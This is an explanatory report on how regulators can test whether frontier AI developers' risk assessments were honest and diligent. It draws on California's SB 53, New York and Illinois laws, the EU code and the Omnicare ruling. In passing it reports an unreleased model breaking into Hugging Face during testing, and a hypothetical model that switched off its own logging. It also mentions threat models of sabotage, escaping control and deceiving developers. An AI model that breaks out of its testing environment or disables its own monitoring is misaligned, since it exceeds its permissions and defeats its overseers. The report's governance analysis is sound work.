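# How regulators can tell whether an AI developer's own risk assessment was done in good faith

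## What developers' risk assessments are and how they fail

An AI developer's risk assessment is its written judgement of how likely its model is to cause serious harm, with the supporting evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, write these assessments about their own products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, for example, covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies began writing these assessments voluntarily. California and the European Union have since written the practice into law, and regulators there now rely on documents written by the companies they oversee.

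A regulator therefore needs a way to tell whether a developer assessed its model in good faith, meaning that its staff believed what they wrote and took the reasonable care that the relevant law requires.

### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, how it tests, and the level of ability or risk, called a threshold, at which it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed the idea, and it later compared the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had thresholds based on a model's abilities,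 but only seven included a stated intention to test models in a way that would not underestimate them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also commit, in its *Safety and Security Chapter*, to notify the EU's AI Office of their frameworks.

The framework covers the whole company. When a developer launches a model, it usually also publishes a system card describing how it trained and tested that model, read mainly by customers, journalists and outside researchers. A system card can contain many pages of test scores without judging how dangerous the model is overall, which is roughly what a risk report adds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. The report must set out the dangers, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining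 risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's own experts draft it, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The board and at least 200 employees see the full text, while the public gets a redacted version. OpenAI has a near equivalent, the Model Report, which it writes to meet European and Californian rules and keeps separate from its system cards.

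The most demanding of these documents is the safety case, which comes from engineering. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to state a scope (who will use the system, and with what safeguards), an objective, an argument that the system meets the objective, and evidence for each step. In one of the paper's illustrations, the objective is that the system has a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. This is a stricter requirement than a framework sets, because a developer could follow its framework exactly without having shown that following it keeps people safe.

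Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator uses it. Nobody in AI has quite reached this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. However, the journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that under the guidelines, someone other than the case's author writes a dissent, the training team has to answer it, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. The board-level safety committee can also read the case, and auditors are supposed to have enough access to check it.

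### From threat model to conclusion

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the stages that established risk standards share: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. AI developers follow much the same order under other names. OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons risk is one example.

A risk assessment begins with a threat model, which describes a path from a model's abilities or behaviour to a particular harm. For example, a person with basic technical training might use the model to make a known biological agent. The developer then sets a threshold along that path. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier of biological risk when it can give such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means significantly more help than the novice would have had from the tools available in 2021.

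Developers can't directly test whether a model would help novices make weapons, because they would have to watch novices make them. They test proxies instead, such as sets of questions about laboratory work, and decide beforehand what score would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. Experts may also probe the model by hand. How much ability a test brings out depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and any further training that the testers give the model. OpenAI therefore treats the ability shown in a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

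If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, or limits on who may use the model. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reports one such decision, made before launch. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Someone then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI writes down its justification, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it.

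Staff have a good deal of discretion in these assessments. They choose the threat model, word the threshold, pick the proxy and decide when they have tried hard enough to elicit the ability. OpenAI describes the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold as partly a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Such judgment seems unavoidable, because the tests measure only proxies for the ability.

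### Why the developer is the one who writes

The developer has the model before anyone else does, along with the training records, the logs of what users do, and many of the people who understand how such models behave. Buhl and colleagues say one merit of safety cases is that they draw on developers' expertise and resources. Outsiders have only the access the developer gives them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

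A favourable assessment also saves the developer money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing those runs need. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Under the same policy, the chief executive and the safety officer determine whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate.

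None of this shows that any given assessment is biased. Constantin's article also reports that OpenAI found against itself, pausing work on its Astra model after concluding that the model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. But outside checks on such judgements are limited. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The European Commission's powers to request information and access to models date only from August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

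### Four routes to the same sentence

Suppose a developer called Tarn is about to release a model. The threat it considers is that a novice could use the model to produce a biological agent. Tarn tests the model on 100 questions about laboratory problems and sets the threshold at a score of 70. The model scores 52, and Tarn publishes the statement "We judge the risk to be low."

Tarn may have made an honest error. Its staff gave the model tools, let it attempt each question many times, hired biologists to improve the prompts, and believed the result. Two months after release, a university group discovered that breaking each question into small steps raised the score to 75. Nobody at Tarn knew of the technique, and a careful team could easily have missed it.

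The same sentence could also follow a perfunctory assessment, in which Tarn goes through the required steps without any real inquiry. One employee runs last year's test script on the Friday before launch, asking each question once, without tools. The model refuses 40 of the questions because Tarn has trained it to decline dangerous requests, and the script marks every refusal as a wrong answer. It answers the other 60 and gets 52 right. Nobody opens the transcripts, so nobody notices the problem, and the employee may sincerely believe the resulting score.

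Or the staff are diligent, and have noticed in everyday use that the model is far better at laboratory problems when it can look at photographs of the failed experiment. They limit the assessment to text questions, test those thoroughly, get 52, and describe exactly what they did. Every statement in the document is true, but the assessment is strategically narrow because Tarn chose its scope to leave out the likely bad news. A reader who doesn't know about the photographs has no reason to ask about them.

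The simplest kind of failure is a deliberate lie. For example, Tarn runs the test with photographs, the model scores 81, and a manager writes that the highest score in any test was 52.

The conclusion and the published score are the same in all four versions, so a regulator with only the document could not tell them apart. The regulator would need evidence of how Tarn reached its judgement: the transcripts, the number of attempts, the messages in which staff settled the scope, and the list of every test they ran. Waiting to see whether harm follows would not settle the question, because the careful team in the first version was wrong and a perfunctory assessment can be right by luck.

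Real cases, such as the incident behind Constantin's article, are harder to classify. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That may well be an honest error, but it would look more like perfunctory work if OpenAI had made little effort to measure the model's abilities before deciding to leave it unmonitored. Pachocki's explanation alone is not enough to tell which it was.

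The line between honest and strategic narrowness is the least clear, since every assessment leaves something out. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage already determines which impacts get emphasis and what counts as success. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. A gap that a developer declares and explains is quite different from Tarn's omission of the photographs, although a declared gap can be convenient too. It is also unclear whose belief counts, because the engineer who set Tarn's scope may know about the photographs while the executive who signs the document does not. Honest error is compatible with good faith, while perfunctory work lacks the care that good faith requires and falsehood lacks the honest belief. Strategic narrowness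 fits this definition awkwardly, because Tarn's staff believe each sentence they wrote but not the overall picture those sentences give.

### Why "unfavourable" and not "negative"

An "unfavourable result" here means a finding that points to higher risk or weaker safeguards, whether the score is high or low. "Negative result" is ambiguous in AI testing, because it could mean that the model failed to show a dangerous ability or that the test went badly for the developer. "Pass" is misleading because most people would expect a model that had passed a safety test to be safe. OpenAI writes of some of its evaluations that "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached", which means that a model passes them by doing well at something dangerous.

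Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to identify a risk does not imply that the risk is low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

### Older forms of self-assessment

Other fields have relied on self-assessment for much longer. A US federal agency must write an environmental impact statement, which reports a major project's environmental effects, before approving the project. Under trial registration, medical researchers enter a trial's plan and main outcome measure in a public register before the first patient enrols. EU law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. British law requires social media and search companies to write online safety risk assessments covering illegal and harmful content on their own services.

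Engineering safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued at the time that following fixed design rules did not make companies think comprehensively about safety. Other critics have since argued that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

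## What the law means by good faith

Good faith requires both honesty and diligence. Lawyers call honesty a subjective test because it concerns what the staff believed, and diligence an objective test because it compares the staff's inquiry with what a reasonable person would have done in their position.

At Tarn, the invented developer, the employee who ran last year's script on the Friday before launch was honest but not diligent. An assessment could also be done diligently but signed dishonestly. Tarn's biologists might test the model thoroughly and find that everything points to a low risk, while the executive who signs the document privately thinks the tests are worthless. An investigator would look for evidence of the executive's dishonesty in messages and testimony, and of the employee's lack of diligence in the test records.

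Some laws use only one of these tests. A ban on knowingly false statements concerns only honesty, while the British rule that an online safety risk assessment must be "suitable and sufficient" concerns the quality of the work. When American courts look for good faith in environmental impact statements, they mainly mean an open mind. California's law on frontier AI combines honesty with diligence.

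### California's exemption

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. "Materially" means, roughly, that the point is important enough to affect a reasonable reader's judgement. SB 53 exempts a statement if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

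Under SB 53, a developer that has published something misleading escapes liability only if it acted both in good faith and reasonably. The law does not define good faith, but here it presumably means honesty, because otherwise the reasonableness requirement would add little. In its wider sense, good faith includes reasonable care and so covers both requirements.

Tarn's honest error would therefore be exempt, since its staff believed a result they had worked hard to check. The Friday employee's honesty would not be enough, and the manager who hid the score of 81 would fail both tests.

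The exemption matters only once someone has shown that the statement was false or misleading, which is hard to do for a statement about risk. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster this year, the year will probably pass without one, whether or not the developer tested the model properly. So an argument about whether "the risk is low" was misleading will usually have to be about the developer's grounds for saying it. SB 53 also doesn't specify who has to prove good faith. Its whistleblower retaliation provisions specify when the burden of proof shifts to the developer, but the exemption has no such clause.

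The exemption covers only statements. A large developer must also comply with its published framework, and breaching the framework is a separate violation that the exemption does not cover. If Tarn promised in its framework that staff would test every model with tools, and the Friday employee tested a model without them, Tarn broke the law even if he was sincere.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for any of these violations, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

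The California Legislature also imposed duties that should leave investigators some evidence. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

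An investigator could therefore compare what a company published with what it removed. But SB 53 does not require companies to hand over the full text on request, so the Attorney General would have to get it by other legal means, such as a subpoena.

### How the exemption entered the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. An earlier draft of SB 53 already banned false or misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 came out of a legislative committee on August 29, 2025 with an amendment that weakened it, and that legislators had weakened it further by September 5.

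The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists the good-faith exemption among the changes legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns since the committee first passed the bill. Legislators had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Adam Billen, who testified for the bill, attributed the final round of amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript.

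The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed the bill, argued that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the final law, which Newsom signed on September 29, does not include this.

This history suggests that legislators wanted to protect developers who were honest and careful but wrong. It gives little support to the argument that honesty alone should be enough, because legislators still required reasonableness even as they made concessions.

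### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has moved towards California's wording. Its earlier text barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions, according to the National Law Review. Tarn's Friday employee would not have broken that rule, because he believed his score. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

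The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ban and exemption almost word for word, so an honest but careless statement can now break the law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Attorney General can then seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will also be able to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California gave no agency such broad power, and New York's office could use it to ask for more of the evidence behind an assessment.

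Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require annual independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its ban on misleading statements and the exemption match California's, and its maximum penalties match New York's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and be audited start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The ban has no later start date, so it seems to apply from 2027.

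The audit could be a real check on good faith. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the ban on misleading statements. Read literally, the act therefore requires the auditor to consider whether the developer's claims about catastrophic risk were misleading and, if so, whether they were honest and reasonable. It is unclear how far auditors will go in practice. The act guarantees the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency only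 a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor may see evidence that the state does not.

Federal policy could still disrupt all three state laws. Davis Polk notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against states over their AI laws.

### The European Union

European law relies less on good faith and more on stated standards and the regulator's own powers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The Act's code of practice describes one way to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies, and it may receive more requests for information.

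Before putting a model on the European market, a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which includes its reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable. The code's Safety and Security Chapter also requires rigorous tests. Their results should be internally valid (the method supports the conclusion), externally valid (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducible.

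The people running the tests need adequate time, staff, computing and access to the model. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the new model counts as similarly safe to an existing one, or safer. Diligence is much easier to judge against these requirements than against the phrase "reasonable under the circumstances". For example, an investigator could compare Tarn's single Friday with the recommended 20 days.

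The European Commission can now demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets it fine a developer that responds to a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European fine applies to developers who act "intentionally or negligently", so a sincere belief is not a defence if the developer was careless in forming it. California's rule is similar in this respect. But the European rule applies to answers given to the Commission, not to everything a developer publishes about risk.

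### When an opinion can mislead

These laws are hard to apply to the most important sentence in a risk assessment, because it is an opinion, such as "We believe the risk is low", on which honest experts may disagree. Anyone with the test records can check a factual claim such as "The model scored 52".

Securities law has faced the same problem, since companies that sell shares also publish opinions about themselves. The leading U.S. decision is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. In its filing for a public share offering, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. The trial court dismissed the funds'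 case because they had not alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. An appeals court revived it, holding that the funds only needed to allege that the opinion was wrong.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both views. It held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves mistaken, since a speaker who says "I believe" admits that they could be wrong. An opinion can still create liability in three ways.

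- **The speaker does not hold it.** Suppose a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, when she knows that they rank second. She has misstated a fact, namely her own belief.
- **It contains a false fact.** She might say she believes the televisions are the best because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, her sincerity about the televisions does not help her.
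- **It leaves out facts about its basis.** A company might write "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Investors expect such an opinion to rest on a meaningful inquiry and to fit what the company knows. If it does not, and the company fails to tell them, the opinion can mislead them even though it is sincere.

The Court limited liability for omissions. A company need not mention every fact that counts against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer doubted it, the company could leave out the doubt, even if the junior lawyer later turned out to be right. Readers must also consider hedges, disclaimers and the customs of the industry. An investor who sues must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge whose omission made the opinion misleading, and the Court called this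 "no small task".

### "We believe the risk is low"

Suppose Tarn publishes this sentence. If the executive who signed it thought the tests were worthless and the risk was high, she did not hold the opinion she expressed. The best evidence would be a message telling a colleague what she really thought.

Tarn might add a reason: "We believe the risk is low because the model could not answer 48 of the 100 questions." In the Friday version that reason is false, because the model refused 40 of the 48 questions and got only eight wrong. Under *Omnicare*, the employee's sincerity would not excuse the false statement of fact. Under SB 53, sincerity would help Tarn, but Tarn would still have to show that the statement was reasonable even though nobody had opened the transcripts.

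Without the added reason, the sentence contains nothing false, and the employee believed it. It could still mislead by omission, because readers of a formal risk assessment expect more evidence than one run of an old script.

*Omnicare* is most useful for judging a strategically narrow assessment, in which every sentence is true and the staff believe each one. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an investor expects an opinion that "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time" (the issuer is the company that sells the shares). Tarn's staff knew how much better the model did with photographs, so an opinion based on text questions alone does not fairly align with what they knew.

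Tarn could reply that it had disclosed that its tests used only text, and that the photographs were just one contrary fact, like the junior lawyer's doubt. This reply seems weak, because a reader who knows the tests used only text still has no reason to suspect that Tarn had seen much better performance with images. The reply would be stronger if one engineer had noticed a slight improvement once or twice and her colleagues had looked into it and disagreed.

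The honest error is the easy case. Tarn's opinion did not become misleading because a university group found a better technique two months later.

All of this is an analogy from securities law, not settled law under SB 53. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court interpreted a federal statute that expressly covers omissions and does not require investors to prove intent to deceive. SB 53 mentions only false or misleading statements, and it exempts those that are honest and reasonable. The justices disagreed about omissions even under the federal statute. The majority read Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion as imposing liability for an omission only where the speaker meant to deceive.

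The case for borrowing the reasoning is still fairly good. The U.S. Supreme Court drew on the much older common law of misrepresentation, under which an opinion from someone with special knowledge can imply that the speaker knows facts that justify it. AI developers have such knowledge of their own models. SB 53's exemption may also make less difference to omissions than it first appears, because a developer that made no proper inquiry would struggle to show that its opinion was reasonable.

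It is harder to say what a reasonable reader of a risk assessment expects. If readers must allow for industry customs, and most developers test their models carelessly, a careless assessment might not mislead anyone who knows the industry. Published standards such as the EU's code reduce this problem because they give readers a basis for their expectations other than common practice.

### Whether liability makes developers say less

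One objection to these laws is that they punish developers for speaking. A company that publishes a detailed and candid assessment gives the Attorney General more statements to challenge, so its lawyers may advise it to publish something vague or nothing at all.

Omnicare made much the same argument, calling any inquiry into the basis of an opinion "hopelessly amorphous" and warning that companies would stop sharing opinions that investors found useful. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this was a policy question for Congress, and that liability for misleading facts did not appear to have silenced companies. It added that sellers have strong economic reasons to talk about their products. That last point is less convincing for AI, because a developer can sell access to a model without publishing any opinion about biological weapons.

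The new laws do not let developers stay silent. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new frontier model. If it publishes nothing, it faces the same maximum penalty as it would for a misleading statement, and it cannot rely on the good-faith exemption. If it publishes an assessment that turns out to be wrong, the exemption protects it as long as the assessment was honest and reasonable.

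This deals with silence better than with vagueness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, and a summary can be very short. The reasoning in *Omnicare* also gives developers a reason to be imprecise. The Court noted that readers infer more investigation from "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" than from a stated belief that there are enough to meet demand. Similarly, a developer that estimates the probability of a catastrophe implies that it did more work than one that calls its safeguards "appropriate", and it has more to defend if it did not do that work.

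Frameworks have the same weakness. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise less. It may also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. New York's law leaves somewhat less room for vagueness because it requires frameworks to describe the developer's procedures "in detail".

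## Does the assessment cover the ways harm could happen?

A developer can publish everything the law requires and still leave out a danger. Tarn considered only the case of a novice with a biological agent, and even a perfect test of that case would not measure the risk of cyberattacks or of a model escaping its developer's control. Checking coverage is a sensible first step for a regulator, because much of the check requires only the published document.

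### Checking against an outside list

Before opening the assessment, the regulator should settle on a list of threat models that someone other than the developer drew up. A reader who works from the developer's headings is unlikely to notice that a threat model is missing.

There are several lists of the ways AI could cause harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies the three threat models that companies' policies most often include: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some policies also cover AI models that copy themselves and run without human help, large-scale persuasion, and models that deceive their developers about their goals. Bengio and colleagues give a broader list that includes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. A regulator enforcing a law on catastrophic risk would probably leave those two out.

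Companies differ a lot in which threats they choose to cover. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's policy covered five kinds of threat, including manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), while Meta's covered two, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

The list should contain paths to harm, because a topic such as "biological weapons" is too broad. Meta's framework splits chemical and biological weapons into five scenarios, ranging from small groups with little skill carrying out laboratory procedures to well-resourced experts developing a new agent. A developer that tested only whether its model helps novices would have covered one end of that range, and marking the whole topic as covered would hide what it hadn't tested. A developer can also define a single path badly, and METR has criticised how Anthropic defined one of its threat models.

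The regulator then gives each entry one of four marks. "Tested" means the developer ran tests relevant to the path and reported the results. "Argued away with evidence" means it gave a reason for not testing, with evidence a reader could check. "Argued away without evidence" means it only asserted the reason. "Absent" means the document contains nothing about the path.

The last step is to check whether the assessment left out areas where testing was likely to reveal a problem. A regulator can often judge this without running any tests. For example, an earlier model may have scored just under a threshold in that area, or a rival's model of similar ability may have crossed one. A company that advertises its model as an expert chemist would also have trouble justifying a decision not to test its chemistry abilities.

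Suppose Tarn sells its new model to laboratories and software companies, with tools that let the model read photographs and run code. A completed check might look like this.

| Threat model | What Tarn published | Mark | Was bad news likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known biological agent | A score of 52 on 100 text questions | Tested | Yes: customers praise its help with photographs of failed experiments |
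| A novice makes a chemical weapon | "Our biology results apply equally to chemistry" | Argued away without evidence | Unclear: nobody has measured it |
| A criminal automates a cyberattack | Six successes in 40 simulated break-ins, with tools | Tested | Yes: coding is its main selling point |
| A state designs a nuclear weapon | A government laboratory's finding that the new model adds nothing to textbooks | Argued away with evidence | No |
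| The model speeds up AI research faster than Tarn can manage | Nothing | Absent | Yes: it writes most of Tarn's code |
| The model sabotages Tarn's own systems | Nothing | Absent | Yes: the previous model twice switched off its own logging |

Tarn tested two of the six threats, but that count means little by itself. A developer that skips five far-fetched threats may have done better work than one that skips a single probable one. The regulator should worry that both absent entries concern Tarn's own use of the model, where the model has the most freedom and where an unfavourable result would have slowed Tarn's staff down.

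The pattern is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Good tests for sabotage are harder to design than tests of laboratory knowledge, so an honest team might have left the sabotage row blank because it didn't know how to fill it. Similar gaps occur outside AI. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, has found whole categories of harm missing from companies' assessments. A row marked "tested" can also be incomplete. Tarn got that mark for biology with questions that left out the photographs.

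### How developers' frameworks score

Few developers explain their coverage well, even in the safety frameworks that are supposed to set it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) and published a reason for every score. Two researchers made the initial scores and two others reviewed them. The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

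Anthropic came first overall with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Risk identification is the area closest to coverage. The median score there was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best performer on every risk identification criterion would score 47%. A typical company could therefore nearly triple its score by copying what its competitors already publish.

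Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they chose them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for documenting why they had excluded others. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, such as plausibility and severity, but didn't explain why the excluded risks didn't meet them. Nine companies scored zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework had promised a dedicated team effort to look for such risks. An outside list of risks can't fill that gap, because it also contains only known risks.

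The marks are deliberately harsh. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The larger limitation is that a framework only records what a company promises to do. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each promise was present, not whether it was adequate, so a company could score well for having a threshold that it had set far too high. A company with careful staff and a thin document would score badly. Some companies also break their promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, and xAI was the only company to publish a step-by-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Yet it released Grok 4 without a model card (a document similar to a system card).

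The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives more recent grades. Seven experts graded nine companies, and for risk assessment they considered the testing that had been carried out, including outside testing, and ignored the companies' promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai failed. One of xAI's faults was a lack of any data on whether its models could automate AI research, one of the three most common threat models.

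Comparing the two exercises suggests that a document's score reveals little about practice. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 22%, 23% and 22% for risk identification on paper, but their grades for actual risk assessment ranged from C+ to D-. The comparison is rough, because the panel used different criteria and had evidence up to June 2026. Still, it is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which reviewers reported a persistent gap between companies' frameworks and their conduct. Even the newer grades depend on what companies choose to disclose. The institute concedes that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

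### Five ways to narrow the scope

A developer can fill in every row of the table and still narrow the assessment, for example by wording a threshold so that only an extreme ability counts. The version of Meta's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored applied its critical threshold only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. One was a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network, from first entry to theft or ransom, at far less than the black-market price. A model that did nine-tenths of the work and left the rest to a human hacker might not qualify. One OpenAI threshold for self-improving AI required a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so a model that quadrupled the pace of research would fall short.

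Extreme thresholds do less harm when lower ones trigger action first, and both companies have lower tiers. A regulator can test the wording by describing the most dangerous model that would fall below the lowest threshold and asking whether anyone would call it low-risk.

Developers can also remove thresholds. A draft of xAI's framework from February 2025 contained specific ones. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of cyberattack ability, and the final framework in August no longer included them. xAI may have had a good reason, such as finding that the tests measured danger poorly. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, when a company changes its framework without explaining why, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or is weakening the framework.

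A developer can also narrow the scope by using results about one danger to judge others, as Tarn did when it applied its biology results to chemistry. Some substitution is unavoidable because no company could test every weapon. Google DeepMind, for example, defines its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by how much a model helps in "reference scenarios". The choice of scenario is sound if the developer can show that the model would become dangerous in it at least as early as in the others. If the developer picks the scenario in which the model is weakest, the result will give unjustified reassurance about the rest.

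An assessment can easily omit internal use by covering only "released models". That leaves out unreleased models that staff are already using, which are often the company's most capable. For example, OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely. An investigator could check this by comparing the date when broad internal use of each model began with the date when its assessment was finished.

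The assessment may also cover a different product from the one people will use, as Tarn's text-only test did. Ziosi and colleagues note that what an AI system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it interacts with. The simplest check is to compare the features listed on the developer's sales page with those switched on during testing. Products also change after launch, and seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had little or nothing on how later improvements, such as extra training or new tools, would affect a model's abilities.

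Finally, a developer can compare its model's risk only with that of competitors' models. Suppose that a novice working without AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon. A rival's model raises that chance to 4 in 1,000, and Tarn's raises it to 5 in 1,000. Tarn's model adds 1 in 1,000 compared with the rival's, but 4 in 1,000 compared with no AI. If ten more developers each release a slightly better model that adds another 1 in 1,000, the chance climbs to 15 in 1,000, even though each developer can truthfully report the small increase over the model before it.

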